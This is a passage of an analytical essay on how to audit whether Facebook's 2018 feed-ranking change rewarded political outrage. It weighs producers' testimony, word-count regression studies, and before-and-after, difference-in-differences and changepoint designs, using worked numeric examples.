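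Brad Parscale, who ran digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, concluded that Facebook was suppressing conservatives. He told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was "a cover word" for reducing the spread of conservative and Trump videos. He may well have been right that the videos were losing reach, but he could not tell why from his reach figures. He said he first noticed political videos declining in mid-2017, months before MSI, and Facebook had a nonpartisan reason to cut back video, since it had come to see watching video as passive.

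In May 2018 Parscale and Ronna McDaniel, who chaired the Republican National Committee, put the complaint to Facebook and Twitter in the committee's *RNC Letter on Political Bias on Social Media Platforms* (2018). The letter lists allegations, including that former Facebook workers had kept conservative stories out of its "trending" section, but gives no figures for reach. Facebook engaged Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator, to hear conservatives' concerns. His *Covington Interim Report* (2019) drew on interviews with about 133 people and organisations, several of whom believed that the January 2018 change had reduced the reach of conservative news more than that of liberal news. The report contains no reach data either. The Republican senator Josh Hawley was right about the method when he objected, in *Senator Josh Hawley Statement on Facebook’s Conservative Bias Audit* (2019), that listening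 to people's concerns "isn't an 'audit'" and called for a third party to examine the algorithm and key documents.

The public counts did not fit the suppression theory well. In *Are politicians being censored on Facebook?*, Nicholson (2018) tested a complaint by the British politician Nigel Farage and found that his average engagement in April 2018 was his second highest since the previous August, excluding December, which one viral post had inflated. In the United States, the steepest falls were on the left. Average engagement on Bernie Sanders's posts had fallen to nearly a quarter of its May 2017 level, and on Elizabeth Warren's it had fallen by a factor of eight or nine. Both declines had begun well before January.

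A conservative publisher's own count gave more support to the Republicans' complaint. According to The Western Journal's *New Study Shows Congress Hit Hard After Facebook Algorithm Change*, interaction rates fell by 37% for Republicans in Congress and 27% for Democrats. The Republicans' rate therefore fell by about 14% relative to the Democrats', so most of the drop was common to both parties. Even if the difference is real, it could have another cause, such as Republicans posting more video.

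Whether a publisher gained or lost engagement after the change seems to have depended a lot on its size. Large mainstream news sites gained engagement in March 2018, while smaller political sites and entertainment or viral sites lost it, according to NewsWhip's *Facebook engagement trends in March* (2018). Someone who ran a small conservative site could have been right about the loss and wrong about the reason. Fox News's first place in early 2019 and the gains that local Republican parties made on local Democrats that year are evidence against the view that the change broadly suppressed conservative posts. They don't prove that Facebook treated conservatives fairly, because high engagement doesn't show how much reach a page would have had under another rule.

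### What people could have known at the time

Much of the most informative testimony was private until 2021.

| Evidence | When it arose | When the public could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions count more than likes, and all count equally | February 2017 | At once, but without the weight of five |
| Comments make up a larger share of engagement on top posts | March 2018 | At once |
| Republican complaints of suppression | May 2018 | At once |
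| Pew's counts for Congress | July 2018 | At once |
| Peretti's email | Autumn 2018 | September 2021 |
| NewsWhip's report on early 2019 | March 2019 | At once |
| Complaints of Polish and Spanish parties | In a report of April 2019 | September 2021 |

Someone who relied on the complaints in this table would have heard only the Republican version in 2018. Reporters covered that dispute as it happened. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and Twitter still trying to convince conservatives they aren’t biased* (2018), for example, covered Facebook's efforts to reassure conservatives. Facebook had also heard from Peretti and several European parties, and could compare their accounts with its own data. Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, told the Washington Post it was "startling" that the company had never disclosed the parties' feedback. Gizmodo has since published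 the party report, which is listed in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, a directory by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues.

Reporters collected more testimony after the leak, but by then the people they interviewed could have read that Facebook rewarded anger. An auditor should give such statements less weight than Peretti's email, which he wrote three years before the story broke.

### Using producers' testimony in an audit

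An auditor should first ask for dated reach data. Ideally, a producer would share every post, including the unsuccessful ones, from several months before a suspected change to several months after it, with the date, format and number of people reached. Someone who doesn't know the reach figures can then label the tone of each post, and the auditor can check whether negative posts gained reach relative to positive ones from the same page. This would have distinguished the two parties in the invented example, because it compares kinds of post rather than a page's total reach.

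Producers sometimes agree to share such records. *Facebook Friends?* (2018) analyses traffic from Facebook to a group of nonprofit news organisations before and after the January 2018 change. Fortune (2024) reported on a study in which the people running five Instagram accounts supplied weekly reach figures after the platform limited political recommendations. The accounts' average reach per post fell by about 65% in ten weeks. All five accounts were progressive, so the study could not show whether conservative accounts had lost as much.

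An auditor therefore also needs accounts from producers with opposed interests, such as rival political parties in Poland. Anna Sikora, who handled social media for the left-wing party Razem, complained that "Facebook wants blood" and said that posts quoting a stupid remark by an opponent reached lots of people. Her team had tried short videos and more posts in groups, with little success. Tomasz Grabarczyk of the far-right Confederation party called it a "hate algorithm", but he was content with it because his party was "good with emotional messages". The two agreed about what the feed favoured, even though it hurt Razem and helped Confederation. According to Polskie Radio, citing NBC News, a Facebook employee wrote that extremist parties in various countries had celebrated the way the new algorithm rewarded provocation.

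The agreement is better evidence of direction than of a change in 2018. Confederation formed late that year, so it had no earlier results to compare. Grabarczyk also said he had noticed little difference after Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, which weakly suggests that the reaction was not the main mechanism. As Parscale's case shows, an auditor should record observations like these separately from the producer's explanation for them.

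Similar complaints from different countries help to rule out local causes. Trump's election can explain angry reactions to Congress, but it poorly explains a Polish party's choice of posts, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Local causes still need to be checked in each country. In Spain, insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics and society rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, according to the risk protection firm Constella Intelligence. A conflict like that could have made attacks more popular under any ranking rule. The most useful countries to compare would have been those where Facebook ran the feed differently, such as the 11 it chose in 2018 for a strategy with more video. If parties there had felt less pressure to attack, their testimony would have been stronger evidence than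 another complaint from a country with the standard feed.

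## Measuring which posts draw engagement

The Polish and Spanish parties told Facebook that attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. Anyone who can download public posts can test that claim on a much larger scale, usually by measuring which words are associated with more shares. The best-known study of this kind, *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021), came out in June 2021, three months before the first newspaper stories based on the leak.

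### From posts to a predicted share count

Rathje and colleagues gathered 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. The Facebook posts came from CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool that collected data from public pages, and the tweets came from Twitter's data service. They labelled outlets liberal or conservative using ratings from AllSides, which classifies media bias. They divided the posts into eight datasets by platform, type of account and political side. Most of the media posts dated from 2018 to 2020 and most of the congressional ones from 2016 to 2020.

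They then counted the words in each post that appeared on several lists. One list contained the names of the best-known politicians in each party, the names of all current Democratic and Republican members of Congress, and about ten labels for each side, such as "leftist" or "right-wing". A Republican name counted as an out-group word in a Democrat's post and as an in-group word in a Republican's. Other lists covered positive words, negative words and "moral-emotional" words, which express both a moral judgment and a feeling.

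The last step is a regression, which finds the set of coefficients that best predicts shares from the word counts:

ln(shares) = a + b₁ × out-group words + b₂ × in-group words + b₃ × negative words + b₄ × positive words + b₅ × moral-emotional words + controls

The logarithm keeps a few very popular posts from dominating the result. The controls were the account's follower count, whether the post contained a link, whether it contained a photo or video, and, on Twitter, whether it was a retweet. Without the control for follower count, a word that large accounts use often would appear to attract shares.

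For liberal news outlets on Facebook, b₁ was about 0.451. If the model predicts 100 shares for a post with no out-group words, the logarithm of that prediction is 4.605. One out-group word raises the logarithm to 5.056, which corresponds to 157 shares. A second word raises the prediction to 246 and a third to 387, because each extra word multiplies predicted shares by the same 1.57. These figures describe a typical post better than the average, which a few viral posts pull upwards. The study describes some of its other results, including its overall average, as percentage increases in the "odds" of a share, but they are percentage increases in the number of shares, because that is what the model predicts.

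### What went with more shares

Out-group words went with more shares in all eight datasets.

| Accounts | Extra shares per out-group word, Facebook | Extra retweets per out-group word, Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal news outlets | 57% | 46% |
| Conservative news outlets | 35% | 29% |
| Democrats in Congress | 58% | 113% |
| Republicans in Congress | 65% | 180% |

The average over the eight coefficients was 67%, the figure most people quote. The results for members of Congress on Twitter raise it considerably. The four Facebook coefficients alone average about 53%, which is the better number for an argument about Facebook.

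Words about political opponents predicted shares far more strongly than anything else Rathje and colleagues counted. Each negative word was associated with 14% more shares, each moral-emotional word with 10% more, and each positive word with 5% fewer. Words about the poster's own side had no clear effect on average. Posts that mentioned only opponents got 2.3 times as many shares as posts that mentioned only the poster's own side.

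Each out-group word was associated with 2.19 times as many angry reactions, and out-group words strongly predicted comments and "haha" reactions. In-group words were associated with 57% more "love" reactions. On the New York Times's Facebook page alone, one out-group word was associated with a 319% increase in angry reactions, according to Lewsey's University of Cambridge account of the research, *Slamming political rivals may be the most effective way to go viral*.

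The angry face was the most used reaction in three of the four Facebook samples, those for Democrats in Congress and both groups of news outlets. Among Republicans, "love" was slightly ahead. The study's discussion section gives the figure as seven of the eight datasets, which can't be right, since only four came from Facebook. The comparison presumably leaves out ordinary likes, which outnumbered angry reactions about nine to one in Pew's counts for Congress. It also covers only politicians and news outlets, and only Facebook had the totals for the whole platform.

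The study counted words that refer to the out-group, which doesn't measure hostility, despite the study's title. One of the most shared posts from a liberal outlet contained an out-group word but simply announced that Trump had been impeached, and people may have shared it because it was big news. Rathje and colleagues checked whether Trump or a few other famous people explained the result. Party labels alone were still associated with 91% more shares per word, so the famous names don't explain it. The check doesn't show how much of the effect comes from hostility and how much from the newsworthiness of political conflict. The angry and "haha" reactions suggest that readers often took these posts as a reason for anger or mockery, which is decent evidence for the hostility explanation.

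### Could the correlation be an accident?

Some people distrust word-count regressions, and Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) explain why in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*. They used six new collections of tweets to test an earlier finding that moral-emotional words increase retweets. Before they added any controls, the finding held in only two. As a deliberately absurd comparison, they then counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. Tweets with more of those letters got more retweets in four of the six collections, and the letter count predicted retweets better than the count of moral-emotional words in five.

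Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, replied with a preregistered replication on 849,266 messages and a pooled analysis of 27 studies by five laboratories. They estimated the increase at 12% per moral-emotional word, down from 20% in the original study. The association therefore seems real, but a larger sample doesn't explain what causes it.

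The out-group result is better supported than the one Burton and colleagues criticized, because it is several times larger and appeared in every dataset. A meaningless letter count could predict retweets through tweet length, since longer tweets contain more of every letter and may also be more interesting. But longer posts also contain more in-group words, which had no clear effect, so length can't explain much of the difference between out-group and in-group words.

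A large number of posts can also make almost any difference look certain. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts. When they treated all 556,946 readings as independent, they found a gap in reach between opposing sides with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. When they compared accounts instead, the gap disappeared. Posts from one Facebook page are not independent either, because they have the same audience and often the same writers. Rathje and colleagues reran their models for news outlets to account for this and got similar results.

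### Shares per post and shares per view

A bigger problem is that the data contained no exposure figures. The number of shares a post receives is a product:

shares = people who were shown the post × proportion of them who shared it

A post's shares equal the number of people who saw it multiplied by the rate at which they shared it. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so each coefficient in the regression adds an effect on exposure to an effect on what people chose to do. If one extra word multiplies shares by 1.67, the same number of people may have seen the post and been 67% more likely to share it, 67% more people may have seen it and been no more likely to share it than usual, or both factors may have risen by 29%. The coefficient is the same in all three cases, but the feed could have favoured the post only in the last two. Even then it might not have, because sharing a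 post shows it to the sharer's friends, so a popular post would reach more people even in a feed that showed the newest posts first.

With view counts, researchers can at least calculate the second factor, engagement per view. Ibrahim and Girmay found that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos drew more engagement per view than videos from the other side, with no detectable difference in reach per follower. They think people mistook a difference between audiences for a shadow ban, a hidden cut in one side's reach. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) divides reactions to news links by views and finds a U-shaped pattern across the political spectrum. Users at both ends commented more per view than those in the middle, and the pattern was strongest for angry reactions.

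The evidence on hostile posts is less clear. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), a study of people using X (formerly Twitter), found that posts expressing partisan animosity had a higher share rate than other content in general, but not than other political posts (0.662% against 0.674%). So these users seem to have been more inclined to share political posts, but not to have preferred hostile ones. However, a ranking algorithm has already selected the posts that users see. If it shows each user only what that user is likely to engage with, posts that would have had low share rates never appear, and share rates differ less among the remaining posts than they would in an unranked feed. Dividing shares by views doesn't correct for this selection.

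### What the comparison with Twitter rules out

Rathje and colleagues found no detectable difference between Facebook and Twitter. Posts about opponents also did well on Twitter, which never used MSI or gave 30 points to a comment. This counts against the idea that Facebook's weights alone explain the result.

The lack of a detectable difference between Twitter and Facebook is only weak evidence that the effect is the same on both. The estimated multiplier per out-group word was 1.2 times as high on Twitter as on Facebook, with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.58, so the data are compatible with a slightly smaller effect on Twitter or a much larger one. With four datasets per platform, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

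Twitter also ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the formula it published in 2023 has the same form as Facebook's. Because both platforms reward engagement, we can't learn whether rewarding it matters by comparing them. We need to know what people do when no algorithm ranks posts.

### Outrage without a ranking algorithm

Perhaps audiences like outrage and would engage with it in any feed. The best evidence for this comes from headline tests, in which a website shows visitors different headlines at random and counts the clicks. Because the assignment is random, a feed's predictions can't affect the comparison. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) analysed 43,932 headlines from such tests at Upworthy. Negative language about an out-group raised engagement by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negative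 language about an in-group. The taste is real, at least among Upworthy's visitors, though clicking on a headline is more private than sharing it or pressing the angry button.

People don't seem to have the same appetite for negativity in general. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* covers more than 150,000 headline tests on 398 news platforms and finds that negative language has no effect on average, but that its effect varies widely between sites. In follow-up experiments, readers who wanted reliable information took negative wording as a sign of manipulation, while those who wanted entertainment were sometimes drawn to it.

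Audiences can also teach people to express outrage. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, trained a classifier to recognise moral outrage and ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. If a user's outraged tweets received twice as many likes and shares as usual one day, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next. The effect was small, and smaller still for people who had been tweeting for a long time. Users whose networks were more politically extreme expressed more outrage whatever their own politics, but responded less to likes.

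Those tweets came from a platform with a ranked feed, so Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments on a simulated Twitter, with 120 participants each. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets that showed them what was normal in their new network. They then chose 30 times whether to post an outraged tweet or a neutral one, trying to get as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them more and more often, even those who had seen only neutral tweets at the start. In the second, one group earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post those.

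Neither experiment used a ranking algorithm, so outrage can spread without one. The experiments show that people learn to post whatever gets rewarded, but the researchers decided in advance which tweets would earn more likes, so the results can't show that real audiences reward outrage. Brady and colleagues point out that on a real platform, the feed affects how many likes a post gets by determining how many people see it. Ranking could therefore be part of how users learn.

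In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tried to simulate a social network without recommendation algorithms. They used a language model to simulate 500 users, each with a personality based on an American election survey. At each step a user could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone. Strongly partisan users ended up with slightly more followers and reposts. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such problems can arise without recommendation algorithms.

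The paper's basic model does, however, include a simple form of engagement ranking. Half of every user's timeline came from accounts the user didn't follow, and the simulation favoured posts in that half that had already attracted many reposts. A variant that filled this half with the newest posts instead supports the paper's conclusion better. In that variant, followers were spread much more evenly, but the link between partisanship and influence got stronger.

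Larooij and Törnberg's simulation is weak evidence about Facebook. The correlation between partisanship and followers in the basic model was 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in followers, and in one of the five runs the correlation was close to zero. The simulation measured how partisan users were, not how outraged their posts were. The language model had also learned from text written by people, some of whom presumably picked up their habits on ranked platforms. Larooij and Törnberg call the findings a starting point.

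### Ranking can amplify an existing taste

Even if all of this is right and audiences do prefer hostile posts, ranking may still help spread them, because a feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement will learn that preference and place hostile posts higher.

Suppose 2% of viewers comment on a hostile post and 1% comment on a friendly one. A feed that puts the newest posts first shows each to 10,000 people, so they get 200 and 100 comments. A feed that favours predicted comments might show the hostile post to 15,000 people and the friendly one to 5,000, so they would get 300 and 50. The audience's taste alone gives the hostile post twice as many comments as the friendly one, and ranking raises that to six times as many.

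An outsider who sees only that a hostile post drew six times as many comments as another post can't tell how much of the difference arose because more people saw it and how much because viewers were more likely to comment on it. The ratio would be the same if both posts had reached the same number of people and viewers were six times as likely to comment on the hostile one. Separating these two effects requires an experiment that gives comparable users different feeds.

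Ranking can also work against an audience's taste. In another variant of their simulation, Larooij and Törnberg promoted posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning. This substantially weakened the link between partisanship and influence, even though the simulated users had the same personalities as before. So even if an audience's taste is the original cause, a platform can still choose how far to cater to it.

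Rathje and colleagues made roughly this argument about Facebook. They wrote that it was unclear how the platforms' algorithms contributed to their results. But in their conclusion, they noted that Facebook had announced in 2018 that it would value reactions and comments more, and that posts about opponents were especially good at attracting both. They suggested that the change "may have helped prioritize posts including out-group animosity".

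This was a good hypothesis, and the researchers reached it without any leaked documents. It requires that posts about opponents draw more comments per view. Their data couldn't establish this, but the headline tests make it plausible. The claim became firmer in publicity for the study, where Lewsey quotes Rathje as saying that the platforms' business model "has ended up rewarding" divisive content. A correlation between words and shares doesn't support that much certainty about the cause.

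### Has the reward changed over time?

If the 2018 change greatly increased the reward for hostile posts, hostility should have become more strongly associated with engagement afterwards. Rathje and colleagues had congressional posts from before and after the change, but they analyzed all the years together.

*Negativity vs. Incivility* (Kim, 2026) followed 1,493 partisan American Facebook pages over 13 years and used language models to label negativity and incivility in posts separately. Negative posts drew more angry reactions but fewer likes, "love" reactions and shares. Uncivil posts drew more engagement of several kinds. Negativity's association with engagement mostly weakened over time, while incivility's stayed relatively stable.

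That stability counts against the view that MSI created the reward for incivility. It fits better with a lasting taste for incivility among followers of partisan pages, which Facebook's feed may have been amplifying both before and after 2018. But it doesn't show that the change had no effect. Kim measured engagement per post, so the data again lack exposure figures. The feed could also have encouraged pages to publish more uncivil posts, as the Polish party described, without changing how much engagement each one received.

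Kim's distinction also helps explain a result that seems to conflict with the outrage case. In *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025) studied about 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries between January 2020 and April 2024. Negative posts got about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts, with no clear difference in shares. Their definition of negative news includes disasters and violent crime, which give readers no political opponent to be angry with. Facebook had also cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero before most of the study period. The result is strong evidence against the claim that Facebook users reward bad news in general, but provides little evidence against the claim that they reward attacks on political opponents.

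The engagement that posts gain by attacking opponents can also change within days for reasons unrelated to ranking. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examines posts by partisan accounts around the attempt to assassinate Trump on 13 July 2024 and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race eight days later. Hostility to the other side was usually the best predictor of engagement, but solidarity with one's own side became a significantly better predictor right after each side's leadership came under threat. An auditor comparing engagement in the weeks before and after a ranking change could easily mistake such a shift for an effect of the algorithm.

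## Using the date of a ranking change

Share counts reflect both what people like and what the feed shows them, but a dated ranking change can help separate the two. People's tastes rarely shift overnight. If engagement with one kind of post jumps when Facebook changes its feed, and nothing else important happened at the time, the change is the most likely cause, though other events are hard to rule out.

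### Before and after, with and without a control group

Suppose a group of pages publishes attacks on politicians as well as other posts, and the platform announces a ranking change at the start of month 3. The figures are invented and show average shares per post.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 99 | 103 | 97 | 101 | 150 | 148 | 153 | 149 |
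| Other posts | 50 | 49 | 52 | 49 | 60 | 61 | 58 | 61 |

A before-and-after design compares the attacks' average in months 1 to 4, which is 100, with their average in months 5 to 8, which is 150. That is a rise of 50%. But the other posts also gained 20%, perhaps because more people were using the platform. A difference-in-differences design treats the other posts as a control group and attributes only the extra growth to the ranking change:

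(150 ÷ 100) ÷ (60 ÷ 50) = 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25

The estimated effect is now 25%. This assumes that without the change, attacks would have grown by the same percentage as other posts, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the change, but the assumption is more believable if the two groups followed similar trends beforehand. The estimate also depends on whether growth is measured as a percentage or as a number of shares. If attacks would have gained the same number of shares as other posts, they would have reached 110 instead of 120, and the effect would be 36%.

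Both designs need a date. An auditor who used the date of the announcement would put months 3 and 4 in the "after" period and find that attacks rose by only 32%, before any comparison with the control group. Changepoint detection finds the date from the data. The simplest version tries every possible split, replaces the figures on each side with their average, and adds up the squared errors. For the attacks, a single average for all eight months gives a total error of 5,034. A split after month 4 cuts this to 34, while a split one month earlier or later leaves about 2,000, so the break comes between months 4 and 5. The method can't show whether the ranking change reached users two months late or something unrelated happened in month 5.

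### A sudden lead for local Republicans

*Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) applied a changepoint model to engagement with the Facebook pages of over a thousand local parties in the United States. The data ran from January 2016 to August 2021, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. Republican and Democratic pages had drawn similar levels of engagement for years, but towards the end of 2018 Republican pages began to draw far more comments, shares and reactions.

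Kissell (2022), in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, gives the total shares for two half-years:

| Local parties | January–June 2018 | January–June 2019 | 2019 divided by 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 150,862 | 1,684,586 | 11.2 |
| Democratic | 222,297 | 800,659 | 3.6 |

Republicans went from getting about two-thirds as many shares as Democrats to getting 2.1 times as many. If Republican shares would otherwise have grown at the same rate as the Democrats', they ended up 3.1 times as high as expected. If Republicans would otherwise have gained the same number of shares as the Democrats, they ended up 2.3 times as high. The shift is large on either assumption. But the Democrats' shares also more than tripled, and the comparison removes the influence of whatever caused that only if it would have helped both parties equally.

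Reuning and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Democratic parties posted more often than Republican ones in the first half of 2019, so Republicans did not gain their advantage by posting more. Because the change affected hundreds of parties, a few viral pages are unlikely to have caused it.

They also checked Twitter and found no matching rise. If Republican supporters had simply become more enthusiastic about their local parties, some of that enthusiasm should have appeared there too. The check is sensible but weak in this case, because a surge of interest among Republicans might hardly have shown up on Twitter. According to an LSE blog post, about 70% of county parties had a Facebook page or group and only 24% were on Twitter, so the Twitter comparison covers far fewer parties. Twitter's users also leaned further towards the Democrats. In a 2019 survey reported by Pew Research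 Center (2020), 62% of American adults on Twitter were Democrats or leaned that way, compared with 50% of those on Facebook.

Pew Research Center found that in the first five months of 2020, the typical Republican member of Congress got more engagement than the typical Democrat on both Facebook and Twitter. The finding covers different accounts at a later date, but it shows that Republicans could gain an advantage without help from Facebook's feed.

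The timing is a bigger problem. Facebook announced MSI in January 2018, but the break came in the autumn, so nearly all of the "before" period in the table falls after the announcement. The November 2018 midterm elections were much closer to the break. Facebook kept adjusting its feed during 2018, and Reuning and colleagues think the break fits what the leaked documents revealed about that year. However, they noticed the break after starting the project in summer 2020 and found the matching explanation when the documents came out in 2021. The match would be more convincing if they had predicted the date from the documents before finding the break.

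"Without the actual algorithm we cannot say what caused the change", Reuning wrote in a tweet quoted by Engadget. The study is good evidence that something on Facebook favoured local Republicans in late 2018, but much weaker evidence that MSI was responsible. The share counts also can't show whether the posts that gained were angry.

### Measuring who sees whose shares

*Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* (Shaw, 2025), a draft paper from the London School of Economics, uses data on how many times people saw each link, which most outsiders lack. Meta supplied the data through Social Science One, a programme that gives academics access to Facebook data. The data cover monthly views and shares from January 2017 to January 2019 and divide American users into five fixed groups, from very left-wing to very right-wing. Meta added random noise to protect privacy, and a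 researcher found an error in the dataset in 2021.

Shaw wanted to know how much a share by one political group increased views in another. He couldn't simply correlate shares with views, because the feed promotes an appealing article to everyone and its shares and views then rise together. He therefore used shares in one month to predict views in the next, while controlling for the article's views in the first month. Those earlier views should reflect most of what the algorithm already knew about its appeal. For a group i that shares an article and a group j that sees it, the equation is

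next month's views in j = β × this month's views in j + (θ − χ × distance) × this month's shares in i + error

The distance is the number of steps between the two groups, from 0 to 4. A share brings θ extra views within the sharer's own group, and χ fewer with each step away from it. Shaw uses χ to measure homophily, the tendency of people to be connected to others like themselves. If θ is 50 and χ is 3, a share brings 50 extra views in the sharer's own group and 38 in the most distant one. If χ rises to 9.7, the most distant group gets about 11.

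Shaw estimated χ separately for each month. It rose over about three months from January 2018, and every month after the rise was higher than every month before it. He reports an increase of 117%, but this figure comes from a coefficient of 1.17 in a regression of the natural logarithm of χ. That coefficient means χ rose to about 3.2 times its earlier level, an increase of about 220%. With his other two measures of political distance, χ rose to 2.4 and 3.5 times its earlier level.

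Even the corrected figure doesn't mean that people saw three times as much from like-minded users, because χ measures how the effect of a share varies with political distance, which is only one influence on what people see. Suppose the update doubled the effect of every share, so that one brought 100 extra views in the sharer's own group and 76 in the most distant one, instead of 50 and 38. χ would double from 3 to 6, although the political mix of the extra views had not changed. A change meant to promote posts shared by friends could easily have had this effect. Shaw also found that the news in people's feeds as a whole did not become more like-minded at the time of the update. He thinks this is because Facebook was showing people fewer posts from the publishers they followed.

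### Which outlets gained, and what the instrument assumes

Shaw then looked at shares of articles from 35 large news outlets, ranked by how reliable the public rated them in a 2017 survey. Outlets scoring below about 0.48 typically gained around 23% in shares in the year after the update, and those above it lost around 20%. The lower group contains CNN, NBC and CBS News as well as Fox News and Breitbart, so a low score does not mean that an outlet publishes fake news. Shaw found a similar pattern with expert ratings. But the upper group includes many newspapers, so a change that hurt newspapers for some other reason would produce much the same pattern.

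Several checks support the inference from timing. The two groups of outlets had moved in parallel before January 2018. Visits to their websites and Google searches for their names did not diverge afterwards, which makes a general shift in the news business an unlikely explanation. Shaw also had view counts, so he could separate exposure from people's willingness to share. Shares per view rose for nearly all the outlets, so the more reliable ones lost shares because people saw them less often in their feeds, not because people who saw them were less willing to share.

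Shaw's claim that homophily caused these changes requires a further step. He uses the date of the update as an instrument, meaning something that changes a suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. With a single date as the instrument, the calculation comes down to dividing one before-and-after change by another:

effect of homophily = change in log outcome ÷ change in log homophily

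One outcome Shaw measures is tribalism, his term for how much more likely people are to share news from their own side than from the other once they have seen it. He estimates that each 1% rise in homophily increased tribalism by 0.44%, which implies a rise of about two-thirds for the whole update. He also estimates that the update raised the average divisiveness of shared articles by about 6%. These estimates use 18 months of data, nine before the update and nine after.

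The divisiveness result comes closest to testing the claim about outrage. Shaw asked a language model to rate the divisiveness of some headlines from 1 to 10, then trained a smaller model on those ratings to score the rest. More divisive articles already got more shares before the update, and the advantage grew afterwards, especially for the least reliable outlets. He advises more caution about this result because the scores contain errors. The scores also cover only headlines, and a divisive headline doesn't necessarily make anyone angry.

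The instrument is valid only if the update affected sharing solely through homophily, which is hard to believe. The update also ranked articles higher for attracting comments, so a divisive article could have been shared more even if nobody's network had become more like-minded. Shaw's calculation would count that increase as an effect of homophily. The low multiplier for interactions between strangers makes his explanation plausible, but that multiplier was only one part of the update.

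At about the same time, Facebook also began to favour news sources that users rated as trustworthy. This probably strengthens Shaw's case, because it should have helped the outlets that he found losing shares. He was more worried that fringe outlets might have lost readers to the less reliable mainstream ones. But outlets outside his sample kept about 88% of news shares from January to March 2018, so there was no sign of this. His before-and-after results are stronger than his claim about what caused them.

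### Testing the method on a known change

On 10 February 2021, Facebook announced that it would test showing people less political content. An outside study of the following years can therefore compare its result with the direction Facebook publicly stated. Studies of the outrage case usually lack such a statement.

Talaga and colleagues analyzed about 5.2 million posts by the 40 news outlets and nearly 400,000 by the 21 non-news pages, which included Netflix, Walmart and the National Football League (NFL). The posts ran from January 2016 to February 2025. They measured each outlet's reactions relative to its own average, so that the largest pages did not dominate, and looked for breaks in the weekly series. Their program involves random sampling, so they ran it 1,000 times and kept only the 11 breaks that appeared consistently.

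They didn't use announcement dates because Facebook may launch a change earlier or later than it says, users may take time to respond, and the company's description of a change may be misleading. After finding the breaks, they fitted a model to the individual posts and estimated the average number of reactions in each period. The table compares the period just before the cuts with the lowest point.

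| Average reactions per post | April 2020–February 2021 | July 2023–March 2024 | Later divided by earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| News outlets | 2,395 | 517 | 0.22 |
| Other pages | 4,438 | 7,879 | 1.78 |

Reactions to news fell by 78%, to 0.22 times their earlier level, while reactions to the other pages rose to 1.78 times theirs. News therefore lost 88% relative to the other pages (0.22 / 1.78 = 0.12). The fall was in the direction announced, and its size makes chance an unlikely explanation.

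However, the 78% fall is measured from a high point, a period that included a presidential election and much of the first year of the pandemic. Compared with the two years before that, when news posts averaged about 1,550 reactions, the fall was 67%. The 88% figure may also overstate the loss to news. If Facebook took news out of people's feeds, other posts had to fill the gap, and some of them may have come from the NFL or Netflix. The control group would then have gained from a change that was not supposed to affect it.

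A fall in the number of news posts can't explain the result, because the outlets published about 597,000 posts in 2021 and 604,000 in 2024. Visits to a sample of their websites were also fairly steady, so people had not stopped reading the news. Talaga and colleagues checked that the number of American Facebook users had not fallen either.

Meta announced in January 2025 that it was ending the restrictions, and reactions to news rose by 85% around that time, compared with 6% for other pages. This fits the theory that the restrictions had caused the earlier fall. But the data covered only about two months, which included Trump's second inauguration, and the rise relative to other pages was too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

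### Why a gradual rollout is easy to miss

The method identified the direction of the change correctly but was slow to detect it. At the first break after the announcement, in March 2021, news fell by 8% relative to other pages, well within the margin of error. The first clear relative fall, of 56%, came in April 2022. An auditor who compared the weeks before and after the announcement would have concluded that little had changed.

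Facebook first tested the reductions on a small percentage of American users and extended the tests over the next year and a half. In July 2022 it said the reductions applied to everyone. For a rollout like this, an auditor needs data for a long period and, if possible, the share of users affected at each stage. An effect that grows as the company includes more users is better evidence than a single jump. Other events also have more time to interfere over a long period, so the control group matters more.

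A successful test of direction doesn't confirm the size of the effect. Meta has not published how far news views fell, so nobody outside the company can check whether 78% is right. Talaga and colleagues used reactions as a substitute for views, and the two were fairly strongly correlated (0.79) where they had data on both. But people can become more or less inclined to react to what they see. Similarly, Shaw found that shares per view rose after the 2018 update.

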